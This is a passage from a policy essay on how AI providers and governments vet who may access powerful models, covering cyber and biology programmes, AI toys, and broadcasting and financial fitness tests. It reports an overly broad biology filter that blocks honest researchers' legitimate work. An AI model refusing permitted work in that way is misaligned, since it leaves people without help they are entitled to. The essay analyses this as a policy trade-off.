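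### Anthropic's release of Mythos

Anthropic started more narrowly in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* puts the number at about 40 and reports that Anthropic thought the model too good at exploiting flaws to release widely. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI's own test, whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, is hard to apply without doing some of that.

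Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Glasswing gave defenders time to repair software before similar models became common or reached attackers. The company then released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with risky cybersecurity work blocked. Meanwhile, it ran a separate Cyber Verification Program for its less powerful models. ITPro dates that program to the launch of Opus 4.7 in April.

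On 6 October Anthropic replaced these arrangements with a single programme. Each of its tiers includes Mythos:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | What Anthropic requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Verified identity or business, a description of the work, basic account security |
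| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Also evidence of expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide quite specific evidence. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm can rely on a single recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have existed for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. These requirements resemble a fitness test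 more than a know-your-customer check.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Specialized Access has no target time because Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

Applicants can at least find out in general terms what might count against them. In October Anthropic listed possible grounds for refusal, including working mainly outside defensive security, being in a country whose government might compel access, and serving mostly military, intelligence or police bodies. A refused applicant can try again after seven days. That is better than Daybreak's rule in August, although Anthropic keeps wide discretion.

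Within six months, access to Mythos had widened from about 40 selected organisations to a programme that an independent researcher with a paid plan could apply to join. This supports proportionate vetting because it shows that strict vetting doesn't have to be permanent, though it leaves open whether 40 was the right number to begin with.

### Programmes in biology

A single bad customer could do the most damage in biology, by using a model to help design a pathogen. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offered selected institutions a less restricted service and admitted that the standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for honest researchers.

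On 16 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to vetted American companies and institutes. Early users included Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI requires customers to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff on secure systems (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). More than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the biological data used to train such models (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). On 11 September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

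OpenAI has another programme, close to a private licence, for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the research to fit the applicant's institutional mission. A vaccine laboratory that wanted to study viruses could easily meet this condition, but an advertising agency could not. Customers must tell OpenAI if their answers change, and report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. A false answer breaches the contract, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

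Scientists without special access can lose a lot. In late August, Anthropic said its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in biology and chemistry had to use the less capable Opus models. The company blocked these questions because it could not yet distinguish cancer researchers' requests from those of would-be poisoners well enough.

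### Where to draw the line

That difficulty affects the whole position, which needs a workable way to distinguish dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. Anthropic began with a very broad biology filter for Fable 5 so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. The broad filter avoided the risk that a narrow one might let something dangerous through, but it also hindered honest scientists.

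Providers' written definitions don't settle the matter either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed documents in which twelve companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often set thresholds using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A company may act more carefully than its documents require, but customers can't predict whether they will be vetted if the provider hasn't defined the threshold.

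Which capabilities are restricted also depends on the model. A security team with Daybreak Blue gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol, even for the same work. OpenAI has a reason to be more careful with a stronger model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that the company delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing. But if general models keep improving, more everyday security work could require vetting.

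Other companies' models may raise the capability level at which vetting is worthwhile. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February, it expected many providers to offer models with strong cybersecurity skills soon, including open-weight ones. Once anybody can download a model that writes good exploits, vetting a weaker model's customers mainly inconveniences the honest ones. Toh and Jain would not let developers publish the weights of frontier models at all, because a developer can't monitor or recall a downloaded copy.

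Supporters of proportionate vetting can reply that the line between dangerous and other capabilities doesn't need to be exact. A wrongly blocked researcher can apply for access, and a provider can move a capability to a lower tier once it proves less dangerous or becomes common. Vetting everybody would create many more mistakes. The completion rates for Blue and Red also show that providers can separate tiers sharply in practice. This reply is fairly convincing where appeals exist, but weaker where a provider gives no reasons and allows no second attempt, because mistakes then go uncorrected.

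Toh and Jain doubt that developers should decide alone what belongs in each tier, since nobody verifies their decisions. They want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to publish the criteria and the evidence that each tier requires.

### Customers of approved firms

Many security companies want these models to help them sell products or services to other businesses, so a provider may vet a company without ever learning who its customers are.

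OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders, but it makes exceptions for partners. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and others may use the models in security products and client services, according to Axios. Some of Anthropic's customers do the same. NopSec, a security company, advertises that its platform can bypass Claude's default blocks on legitimate security work because Anthropic has vetted the company. NopSec's clients benefit from this without being vetted themselves.

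Anthropic responds by restricting what those clients can get. It argues that direct access is the greatest danger because it lets a user try to steer the model towards something harmful. If a product returns only a suggested repair for a vulnerability, its user cannot ask for an exploit instead.

Anthropic therefore reviews each service or product separately. An approved firm can apply to have its own staff run Claude for a client and hand over the finished work. In October, approved firms could not yet apply to sell a product, but Anthropic now considers applications for defensive tools whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

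This is a good solution for many products, but a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. A tool that examined anybody's software could help an attacker find a way into systems whose owners had not yet installed the patch. Anthropic intends its own scanning tool for code that the customer owns, so the tool's safety depends partly on customers scanning only their own code.

Cloud platforms make this harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic are reluctant to relax safeguards where they can't monitor how their models are used. OpenAI warned in April that it may see less of the user and the purpose when a request comes through another company's platform, and that it might limit its permissive models there. Anthropic restricts its cybersecurity programme on Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet let people review automated safety alerts.

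### Toys and companions

None of these programmes would have examined FoloToy or Alilo, because their toys needed no special capability to tell a child where to find a knife.

A defender of proportion might accept this because a bad toy hurts people one household at a time and a shop can stop selling it, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. But small harms add up when a product is popular. Suppose a companion app (a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner) has ten million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them. That is 100 people, even though no single conversation would look like a catastrophe. H in the formula includes all the damage a customer does, so a large enough consumer product could justify vetting without any dangerous capability in the usual sense.

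Toh and Jain's scheme shows how easily checks can miss a toy. They would assess a system's capability, autonomy, field and purpose, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. Their high-consequence fields include aviation, finance and biological design, but not products for children. If judged by its purpose, Bramble's bear might count as a simple educational product and need almost no checks. The frontier model behind it would put it in the top tier, along with every invoice reader built on the same model.

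A better version of the position would define danger by the audience as well as the capability. Instructions for lighting a fire are useful to an adult camper but dangerous to a five-year-old. Products for young children could then require vetting, as exploits and pathogens do. Anthropic already has a procedure that would suit them. Before a security firm can sell a tool built on Anthropic's cleared models, it has to explain what the tool does, who uses it and how customers interact with it, and a named company officer has to sign off. Bramble could provide the same information about a bear in an afternoon.

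The provider would find it harder to judge Bramble's competence than a penetration tester's. Penetration testers have certificates and accreditations that Anthropic can look up, but running a chatbot for small children has no comparably established credential. It would also be hard to stop adding to the list. Companions for teenagers and therapy apps belong on it at least as much as talking bears do, and each addition would make more honest firms wait for approval.

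## The case for a fitness test like those for broadcasters and financial firms

Judging a company's competence to sell a talking toy would be hard, but regulators of broadcasting and finance routinely make similar judgements. In Britain, a company generally can't run a television channel or manage other people's investments until a regulator is satisfied that it is "fit and proper". Under a similar test for deployers, somebody would assess Bramble's honesty, competence and finances before it got access to a model, and would keep assessing them afterwards. The test would apply to Bramble because it makes products for children, even though its bear needs no dangerous capability.

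### How Ofcom decides who may broadcast

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, licenses television and radio services. The Broadcasting Acts of 1990 and 1996 forbid it to give anyone a licence unless it is satisfied that they are fit and proper to hold one. If it stops being satisfied, it must do all it can to remove their licence. Ofcom can therefore refuse or take away a licence without proving that the broadcaster is unfit.

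In 2012, after journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked people's phones, Ofcom had to decide whose conduct counts when it judges a broadcaster's fitness to hold a licence. British Sky Broadcasting (Sky) did not own the newspaper, but News Corporation controlled the newspaper's publisher and owned about 40% of Sky's parent company. James Murdoch had chaired both the publisher and Sky's parent. Ofcom reasoned in its *Decision Under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* that conduct outside broadcasting had to count, because otherwise somebody guilty of very serious wrongdoing could keep a licence as long as the wrongdoing had nothing to do with television. The conduct of directors, large shareholders and anyone else with influence over the company could count too.

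In 2008 Murdoch approved a settlement with one hacking victim for at least £425,000 in damages, 70% more than the highest sum the company's barrister thought likely. He had not asked to see the barrister's opinion. Ofcom concluded that he had repeatedly fallen short of what it expected of a chief executive and chairman, but that the evidence did not show he knew of widespread wrongdoing.

Sky kept its licences. It had a good record of following the broadcasting rules, and Ofcom had no evidence that Sky took part in the hacking at the newspapers. Murdoch was no longer chairman, and only three of the other 13 directors had roles linked to News Corporation. One powerful person's poor judgement did not make the whole company unfit. Ofcom's duty is ongoing, so the question stayed open. According to a later Ofcom *Decision Under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, Sky's fitness came up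 again in 2017, when 21st Century Fox proposed to buy the rest of the company.

Ofcom revoked the licences of RT, a news channel funded by the Russian state, in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ofcom's *Notice of a Decision Under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* defines the central question as whether the company can be expected to be a "responsible broadcaster". Ofcom had recorded 15 breaches of its rules by RT up to 2017 and seven more in 2018, for which it fined the company £200,000. It recorded none in the almost four years before the invasion, but then opened 29 investigations into four days of RT's war coverage.

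Ofcom revoked the licences before finishing any of its 29 investigations, though it later found breaches in all of them. It relied largely on a prediction that a broadcaster subject to a new Russian law could not report the war impartially. Under the law, journalists faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false" information about the army. The procedure took ten days from the first formal notice. RT said that this was too little time to respond and declined to attend a hearing. Ofcom accepts that revoking a licence seriously interferes with free expression, and says that it therefore sets a high threshold.

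CGTN, a Chinese news channel, lost its British licence in 2021 on different grounds. According to Ofcom's *Notice of revocation of Licence Number TLCS000575 held by Star China Media*, the law requires the licence holder to have general control over what the service shows. Ofcom found in its *Decision* (2021) that Star China Media, the licence holder, had no editorial responsibility for CGTN's output. Ofcom therefore didn't need to decide whether the company was honest or competent.

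### Character in American broadcasting

In the United States, section 308(b) of the Communications Act requires applicants for a station licence to provide whatever facts the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requests about their citizenship, character and other qualifications. For many years the FCC had no written policy on character, and its decisions were sometimes inconsistent. In 1986 it limited its review of character mainly to breaches of broadcasting law and to dishonesty, such as lying to a government agency. In 1990 it decided that any conviction for a felony (a serious crime) was relevant. It normally considers only misconduct that a court or another body has already ruled on, including how serious, frequent and recent the misconduct was and what the company has done to put it right.

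Judge Garland (2000) reasoned in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that willingness to break serious laws is relevant to holding a broadcasting licence, even when the crime is unrelated to broadcasting, because the FCC depends on its licensees' honesty in a "largely self-policing" system. Michael Rice owned three companies that ran five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. The FCC revoked the companies' licences after a court convicted him of sexually abusing five children, and the companies objected that the crimes had nothing to do with radio. The companies had also told the FCC that Rice played no part in running the stations, when he was extensively involved.

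In 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO General's television licences in Boston, Los Angeles and New York for several reasons. RKO's parent company, General Tire, had admitted to a great deal of corporate misconduct, which RKO had kept from the FCC. RKO had also filed inaccurate financial reports. In the early 1960s, both companies had made deals in which other firms bought advertising in return for business elsewhere.

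Judge Mikva (1981), in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, upheld only the Boston refusal, and only because RKO had not been candid with the FCC. The FCC had judged the reciprocal deals by a standard that was not clear when RKO made them, and had earlier ruled that much the same conduct did not disqualify the company. Mikva also doubted that the FCC could predict RKO's behaviour in 1980 from its conduct in 1961 to 1964. The FCC had also decided, without giving RKO a hearing, that the company knowingly falsified its financial reports. The dispute began in 1965, and in 1981 the court sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC.

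### The Financial Conduct Authority's tests

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tests both British financial firms and the people who run them. A firm must meet a set of threshold conditions for as long as it operates. It needs adequate money and staff, the FCA must be able to supervise it effectively, and it must be suitable. The FCA's *COND 2.5 Suitability* lists what suitability depends on, including the firm's connections, the complexity of its business, its openness with the regulator, its managers' skill and probity, and how easily criminals could use it.

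The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists the three most important considerations for individuals: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026) explains what each covers. Evidence about honesty includes convictions, disciplinary findings, justified complaints, dismissals and involvement with firms that became insolvent or lost a licence. Competence means having the training, experience and time to do the job. Financial soundness includes matters such as bankruptcy and unpaid court debts, but having little money doesn't alone count against anyone.

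None of this evidence automatically leads to refusal. A conviction matters more if it is recent, serious and relevant to the job, and less if the person has since reformed. Guidance that took effect on 1 September 2026 explains when private conduct counts. Dishonesty always counts, but lawful opinions posted on social media generally don't, even if colleagues find them upsetting.

A financial firm has to assess its own candidates for senior management roles and then get the FCA to approve each one. It also has to certify less senior staff who could do significant harm, and recertify them every year. Britain is now cutting back these requirements. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms said annual certification meant thousands of assessments, and that several said the certificate had become a formality. The government also wants to let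 firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360 UK's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that this could let in unsuitable people.

In October 2026 UK regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA estimates the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year. The government still intends to hold senior managers individually accountable. Anyone copying the British system for AI would therefore do better to test the few people who run a deployer than everyone who works on its product.

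### What the tests have in common

All these regulators make applicants supply evidence about themselves. They rely heavily on past conduct because they are trying to predict how a company will behave when nobody is watching. They also look at the people in charge. The FCA approves individual senior managers, while Ofcom and the FCC judge a company partly by who controls it.

A firm has to remain fit after it first passes the test. Ofcom and the FCA can reconsider a firm at any time, and RKO had to apply for renewal every three years. Companies can also defend themselves. Ofcom sent Sky and James Murdoch its provisional findings and considered their replies before publishing its decision. RKO got a court to reject most of the FCC's reasons, and a firm that the FCA refuses can take its case to an independent tribunal.

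AI providers' trusted-access programmes already include parts of this approach, such as evidence of expertise and continuing duties to report. They mostly lack a dependable way for applicants to learn why they were refused and to appeal.

### Why a deployer's character might matter

Few people have proposed exactly this kind of test for deployers. The best-known proposals for AI licences mainly cover companies that build models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body later that year, for sophisticated general-purpose models and for models in high-risk uses. Microsoft's 2023 policy blueprint proposed a know-your-customer check, which is less demanding than a fitness test. Toh and Jain's independently set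 tiers come closer to one. An advocate of a full fitness test would have to take most of the argument from broadcasting and finance.

Garland's point about self-policing applies to Bramble because the provider sees so little of the finished toy, and Bramble can change the bear the day after it passes a test. Everyone depends on Bramble to keep the safeguards in place and report failures, so its honesty matters for as long as it sells the bear. This is truer of toys than of most software, because an office worker who gets a strange answer from an invoice reader can complain to the company, but a five-year-old may not realise that anything is wrong.

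A fitness test would also let a provider refuse a business for dishonesty alone. It could refuse the Amazon sellers who listed young children's toys as being for older teenagers, because they misled the shop. A provider that polices only conduct would have to wait until their toys said something harmful, or at least broke a usage rule. American broadcasting law treats dishonesty towards the regulator just as seriously. In the Missouri case, the companies conceded that deliberately misleading the FCC would be sufficient grounds for taking away their licences.

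Testing named people would make bans harder to evade. A banned toy company can close and reopen under another name in a week, but its director can't change identity so easily. The FCA asks whether a candidate has been involved with a business that lost its licence, so a bad record still counts when the person moves to another firm. If FoloToy did get round OpenAI's ban by using another name, a rule to stop directors of a banned company from returning with a new one would have made that harder, at least if somebody had verified who the directors were.

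Advocates could limit a fitness test for deployers to a few uses, such as products for young children, companion apps and therapy. This would answer the objection that the test would be absurd for a firm that wants to summarise invoices, since everyone else would need to provide only a payment card and an email address. Financial regulators already adjust their demands to the firm. The FCA tells firms to consider the nature, scale and complexity of their business when they assess somebody, and what is enough for a small insurance broker wouldn't be enough for an international bank.

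### Putting Bramble through the test

Suppose Bramble is 14 months old and has £200,000 in the bank. Its managing director used to run a baby-monitor company that went into liquidation in 2023. Its only engineer previously built chatbots for hotels. An investor owns 35% of the shares but has no seat on the board, and another of the investor's companies once recalled 8,000 electric scooters because their batteries caught fire. Bramble could provide the following evidence under the FCA's three headings and a fourth taken from the CGTN case.

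| Question | Evidence Bramble would provide | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it honest? | Criminal records, past directorships, court judgments, recalls, earlier bans by AI providers, what it has told shops about the bear | A public regulator, which can demand documents. A provider can search public records and its own list of bans |
| Is it competent? | Staff experience, a plan for complaints, records of long test conversations, the name of somebody who can switch the bears off | A child-safety specialist for the conversations, the provider for the prompt and filters |
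| Is it financially sound? | Accounts, unpaid debts, insurance against a recall | An accountant or insurer |
| Does it control the product? | Contracts showing who writes the system prompt, who holds the API account and who can change the model | The provider if it sells directly, otherwise the reseller |

The honesty criteria fit quite well. The FCA would ask about the liquidation of the director's baby-monitor company, but its judgement would depend on why the company failed. A supplier going out of business would show little about the director's honesty, but if the company failed because the director had falsely told parents that the monitors stored no recordings, that would be a strong reason to keep the director away from a toy with a microphone.

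The investor's scooter recall is harder to assess. Under its 1986 policy, the FCC would have ignored it, because a faulty battery doesn't involve lying or breaking broadcasting law. Ofcom might consider it, depending on how much influence the investor has over Bramble. The FCA would consider how relevant and important the recall was. A test for deployers would need its own rule for such cases, which should be written down before anyone applies. RKO got into years of litigation partly because the FCC changed its mind about which conduct mattered.

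The competence criteria fit badly, because children's chatbots have nothing like the training and competence rules that the FCA wrote for particular jobs. Being able to write a system prompt doesn't show that Bramble's engineer can foresee what a bored child will ask a bear after two hours. An examiner could usefully check practical arrangements instead, such as who reads complaints at weekends and how quickly Bramble can take every bear offline. But the best evidence of competence would be a bear that behaves well, which an examiner can establish only by testing it.

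The financial criteria need a different purpose from those for banks, whose customers may lose their savings if the bank fails. If Bramble fails, its server may go on answering children after the staff have left, or a buyer may acquire recordings of the children's voices. An examiner should therefore ask who would switch off the server and delete the recordings. Bramble would also need money for a recall. If it had sold 20,000 bears, refunding £70 for each and paying £5 in postage would cost £1.5 million, more than seven times its cash. A rule requiring that much capital would exclude nearly every small toy maker. Requiring insurance would be more reasonable, if an insurer were willing to price the risk.

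The question about control fits this case better than any of the FCA's three questions. Suppose Bramble bought the bear's electronics, system prompt and AI service from a factory that supplies a dozen toy brands. Bramble's clean record would then be little guide to how the bear will behave. By the reasoning in the CGTN case, the factory should take the test, because it decides how the bear talks. The question would also have been useful with Alilo, because OpenAI could not identify Alilo's connection to its models.

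One examiner might admit Bramble on condition that it buys recall insurance, makes the managing director personally responsible for safety, and reports any serious incident within a day. Another might refuse until it hires someone who knows about young children. Both decisions would be defensible, so Bramble would need to know the reasons for the decision it received and have a way to challenge it.

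It would also need an answer quickly. The FCA (2026) reported deciding 94.7% of recent applications under its senior managers regime within two months. That is fast for a regulator that investigates people's records, but a toy maker that applied at the end of October could still get its decision too late for Christmas sales.

### How far the comparison holds

Governments began licensing broadcasters partly because radio spectrum is scarce. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so somebody has to choose between them. RKO was defending its licences against companies that wanted the same channels. Access to an AI model is not scarce in this way. A provider may run short of computing power, but it can ration that by price, and Bramble's account doesn't prevent another toy maker from opening one.

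Scarcity can't be the whole reason for modern broadcasting rules, though, because Ofcom also licenses satellite and cable channels. In the RT decision, Ofcom said the main reason for regulating broadcasters was to protect audiences from harm. It also cited a court's view that broadcasting needs special rules because of its "immediacy and impact". That reasoning applies to Bramble at least as well as to a news channel. The bear speaks directly to a young child, often with no adult in the room, and the child may trust it more than a television.

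But broadcasting is public. Ofcom received 960 complaints about RT in less than a month, and its staff could watch the programmes themselves. Each conversation with a bear is different, and usually only one child hears it. Ofcom also judged RT's fitness partly from ten years of rulings on its programmes. An examiner would rarely have such a record for a deployer, and never for a new one. The deployer's honesty matters more when conversations are private, but the examiner also has less evidence of it.

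Financial regulation has a different basis. Customers hand over money they may not get back for decades, and most can't tell whether the firm is sound. One bank's failure can also bring down others. Most deployers don't hold customers' savings, and the collapse of one, such as a toy maker, won't endanger the others.

Some deployers hold something that customers can't easily get back. A therapy app may store things its users have told nobody else, and a talking toy may record a child for years. Parents can't judge from the box how well Bramble protects those recordings or what the bear will say, just as savers can't inspect a bank's loans. This part of the comparison is sound for toys, companion apps and therapy apps, but not for an invoice reader, whose customers are businesses that can check its work. The reasons behind existing fitness tests therefore support testing a few kinds of deployer,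 but give little support for testing all of them.

The comparison is weakest when the provider runs the test. Parliament and Congress gave Ofcom, the FCA and the FCC their powers, and courts can overturn their decisions. No legislature has given OpenAI or Google such powers. Both companies earn money from the deployers they admit, and compete with some of them. A provider that judged Bramble's character would have much of the FCC's discretion but no judge like Mikva to correct it.

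Finance offers one example of a test run by a private company. A British firm can do some regulated business without its own authorisation if an authorised firm takes it on as an "appointed representative". The authorised firm must satisfy itself that the representative is solvent and suitable, and it accepts responsibility for the business the representative does on its behalf, so it has good reason to choose carefully. An AI provider in the same position would share responsibility for what Bramble's bear told children. It would probably examine Bramble more thoroughly than any provider does today, but it might also decide that toy makers weren't worth the risk.

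## The case for leaving the decision to government

If a provider turned away all toy makers, nobody outside the company could overturn that decision. One alternative is to let a public body decide. On this view, a private seller lacks the legitimacy to judge which businesses are fit to use its models, the power to investigate them, and any duty to treat them fairly.

The legitimacy of whoever decides matters most where reasonable people disagree, as they do about AI products for children. Google's terms rule out such products, while OpenAI and Anthropic allow them, and parents had no vote on either policy. A legislature could be as strict as Google, but it would have to defend the rule in public, and voters could replace its members.

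A provider also has little power to investigate. When Alilo advertised a toy rabbit that ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI could search its own traffic, but it couldn't force Alilo to name its supplier or a cloud company to disclose its records. A regulator could have demanded the contracts from whoever imported the toy. It could also keep one list of banned companies and directors for every provider to check.

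As for fairness, a company may generally choose its customers if it keeps its contracts and obeys discrimination and competition law. OpenAI can refuse to verify a business without explaining why. A public agency usually has to give reasons, and a court can set aside an arbitrary decision.

### Why the state may be worse

Opponents of government vetting worry about these same powers. A business that the state rejects can't turn to another provider, so one official's mistake or grudge can force the business to close.

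The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued before the events of June 2026 that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It preferred to build on the voluntary tests that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already ran on new models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has a similar fear. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

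That example is hypothetical, but the Trump administration had already quarrelled with one provider. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

A state's bias can be political and affect everyone, whereas a provider's is mostly commercial and affects only its own customers. But courts can restrain a state better than they can restrain a private seller, provided the state takes a legal route that gives a refused business a decision it can appeal.

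### Making cloud companies identify their customers

Under the mildest approach, the government requires sellers to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious customers, but does not decide individual cases itself.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed this for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train frontier models. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim did not want to ban such rentals. They pointed out that nobody can take back a chip after exporting it, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

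Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, which the government would revise as training methods improved. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for their bills and can convert them into operations. For example, if a customer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 10²⁵ operations. The cloud company can calculate this without looking at the customer's data. Above the threshold, the company would have to verify the customer's identity and tell the government about anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then order the company to deny them access.

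In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule with a different scope. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require American cloud companies to identify every foreign customer before opening an account, however little computing power the customer wanted. They would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the business or exercises substantial control over it. They would also have to ensure that foreign resellers ran the same checks. A separate provision covers reports on the training of large AI models.

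Bramble is British, so if it rented its server from AWS it would have to identify itself and name the investor who owns 35% of its shares. An American toy maker with American owners would be exempt once AWS had confirmed its nationality and ownership. The rule covers services on which customers can run their own software, so it probably doesn't cover an account that only sends requests to a finished model. Egan and Heim's scheme wouldn't apply to Bramble because it covers only companies that develop models, not those that just use them.

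Neither proposal would test whether Bramble is competent or honest. The rule would at least require each cloud company to have written procedures for refusing or closing the accounts of customers who fail the check, restricting accounts while checks continue, and offering redress to people it couldn't verify.

The rule was still a proposal in May 2026, more than two years after the Commerce Department published it. It was meant to carry out two executive orders. President Trump rescinded one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, on his first day back in office.

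### How the EU divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives each company in the chain its own duties. It defines "deployer" more narrowly than most people do in arguments about vetting, as an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with one. A company that sells an AI product under its own name is the provider of that product, even if another company built the model inside. Bramble would be the provider of the bear, and OpenAI or Anthropic would be the provider of the general-purpose model.

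The provider must document the model and give companies like Bramble the information they need to build on it safely. If the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act does not require the provider to investigate Bramble, though the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard.

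Bramble would have to make clear that the bear is an AI. It must not exploit children's vulnerability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The Act imposes much heavier duties on products it classes as high-risk. These duties include risk management, testing and, before sale, a formal assessment that many companies may carry out themselves. Toys fall into that class only in some cases, roughly where EU toy law requires an outside body to assess them.

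Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. They must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs and keep its logs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

A business can move from one category to another by changing what it bought. If a hotel takes a general chatbot and sets it to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act counts recruitment as high-risk. A separate test applies to changing the model itself. Under Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a business that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A business that doesn't know the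 original figure can use as the threshold a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Bramble is far below this threshold. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, at roughly six operations per weight for each token. That is about a ten-millionth of the computing that would make Bramble the provider of a model with systemic risk. Writing a system prompt involves no training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold, though either method could make a gentle bear nasty. The threshold measures how much computing a business has done, which is a poor guide to how much it has changed the model's behaviour.

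The Act therefore places duties on deployers, in both senses of the word, but does not require them to hold a general licence. No official would check whether Bramble's director is honest before the bear went on sale. Authorities can fine the company or take the product off the market afterwards, so the European approach is closer to product-safety law than to Ofcom's test of who may broadcast.

### The June order in the United States

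The American government had no comparable statute when Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners.

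The order therefore gave the government a part in choosing a provider's first customers, without defining what would make a company trustworthy. It also disclaimed any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and it created no rights enforceable against the government in court.

Just Security, an online law journal, explained that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed a licence by this order alone. It would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. In the same journal, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, noted that developers who took part would have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record behind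 it would be classified and the standard was undefined.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. At 5.21 pm that Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The department used export-control law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export to that person's country. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that the government had never used this authority to control access to a model before.

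In response to an order about foreigners, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including every American customer. It already checked some consumers' identity documents, but it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

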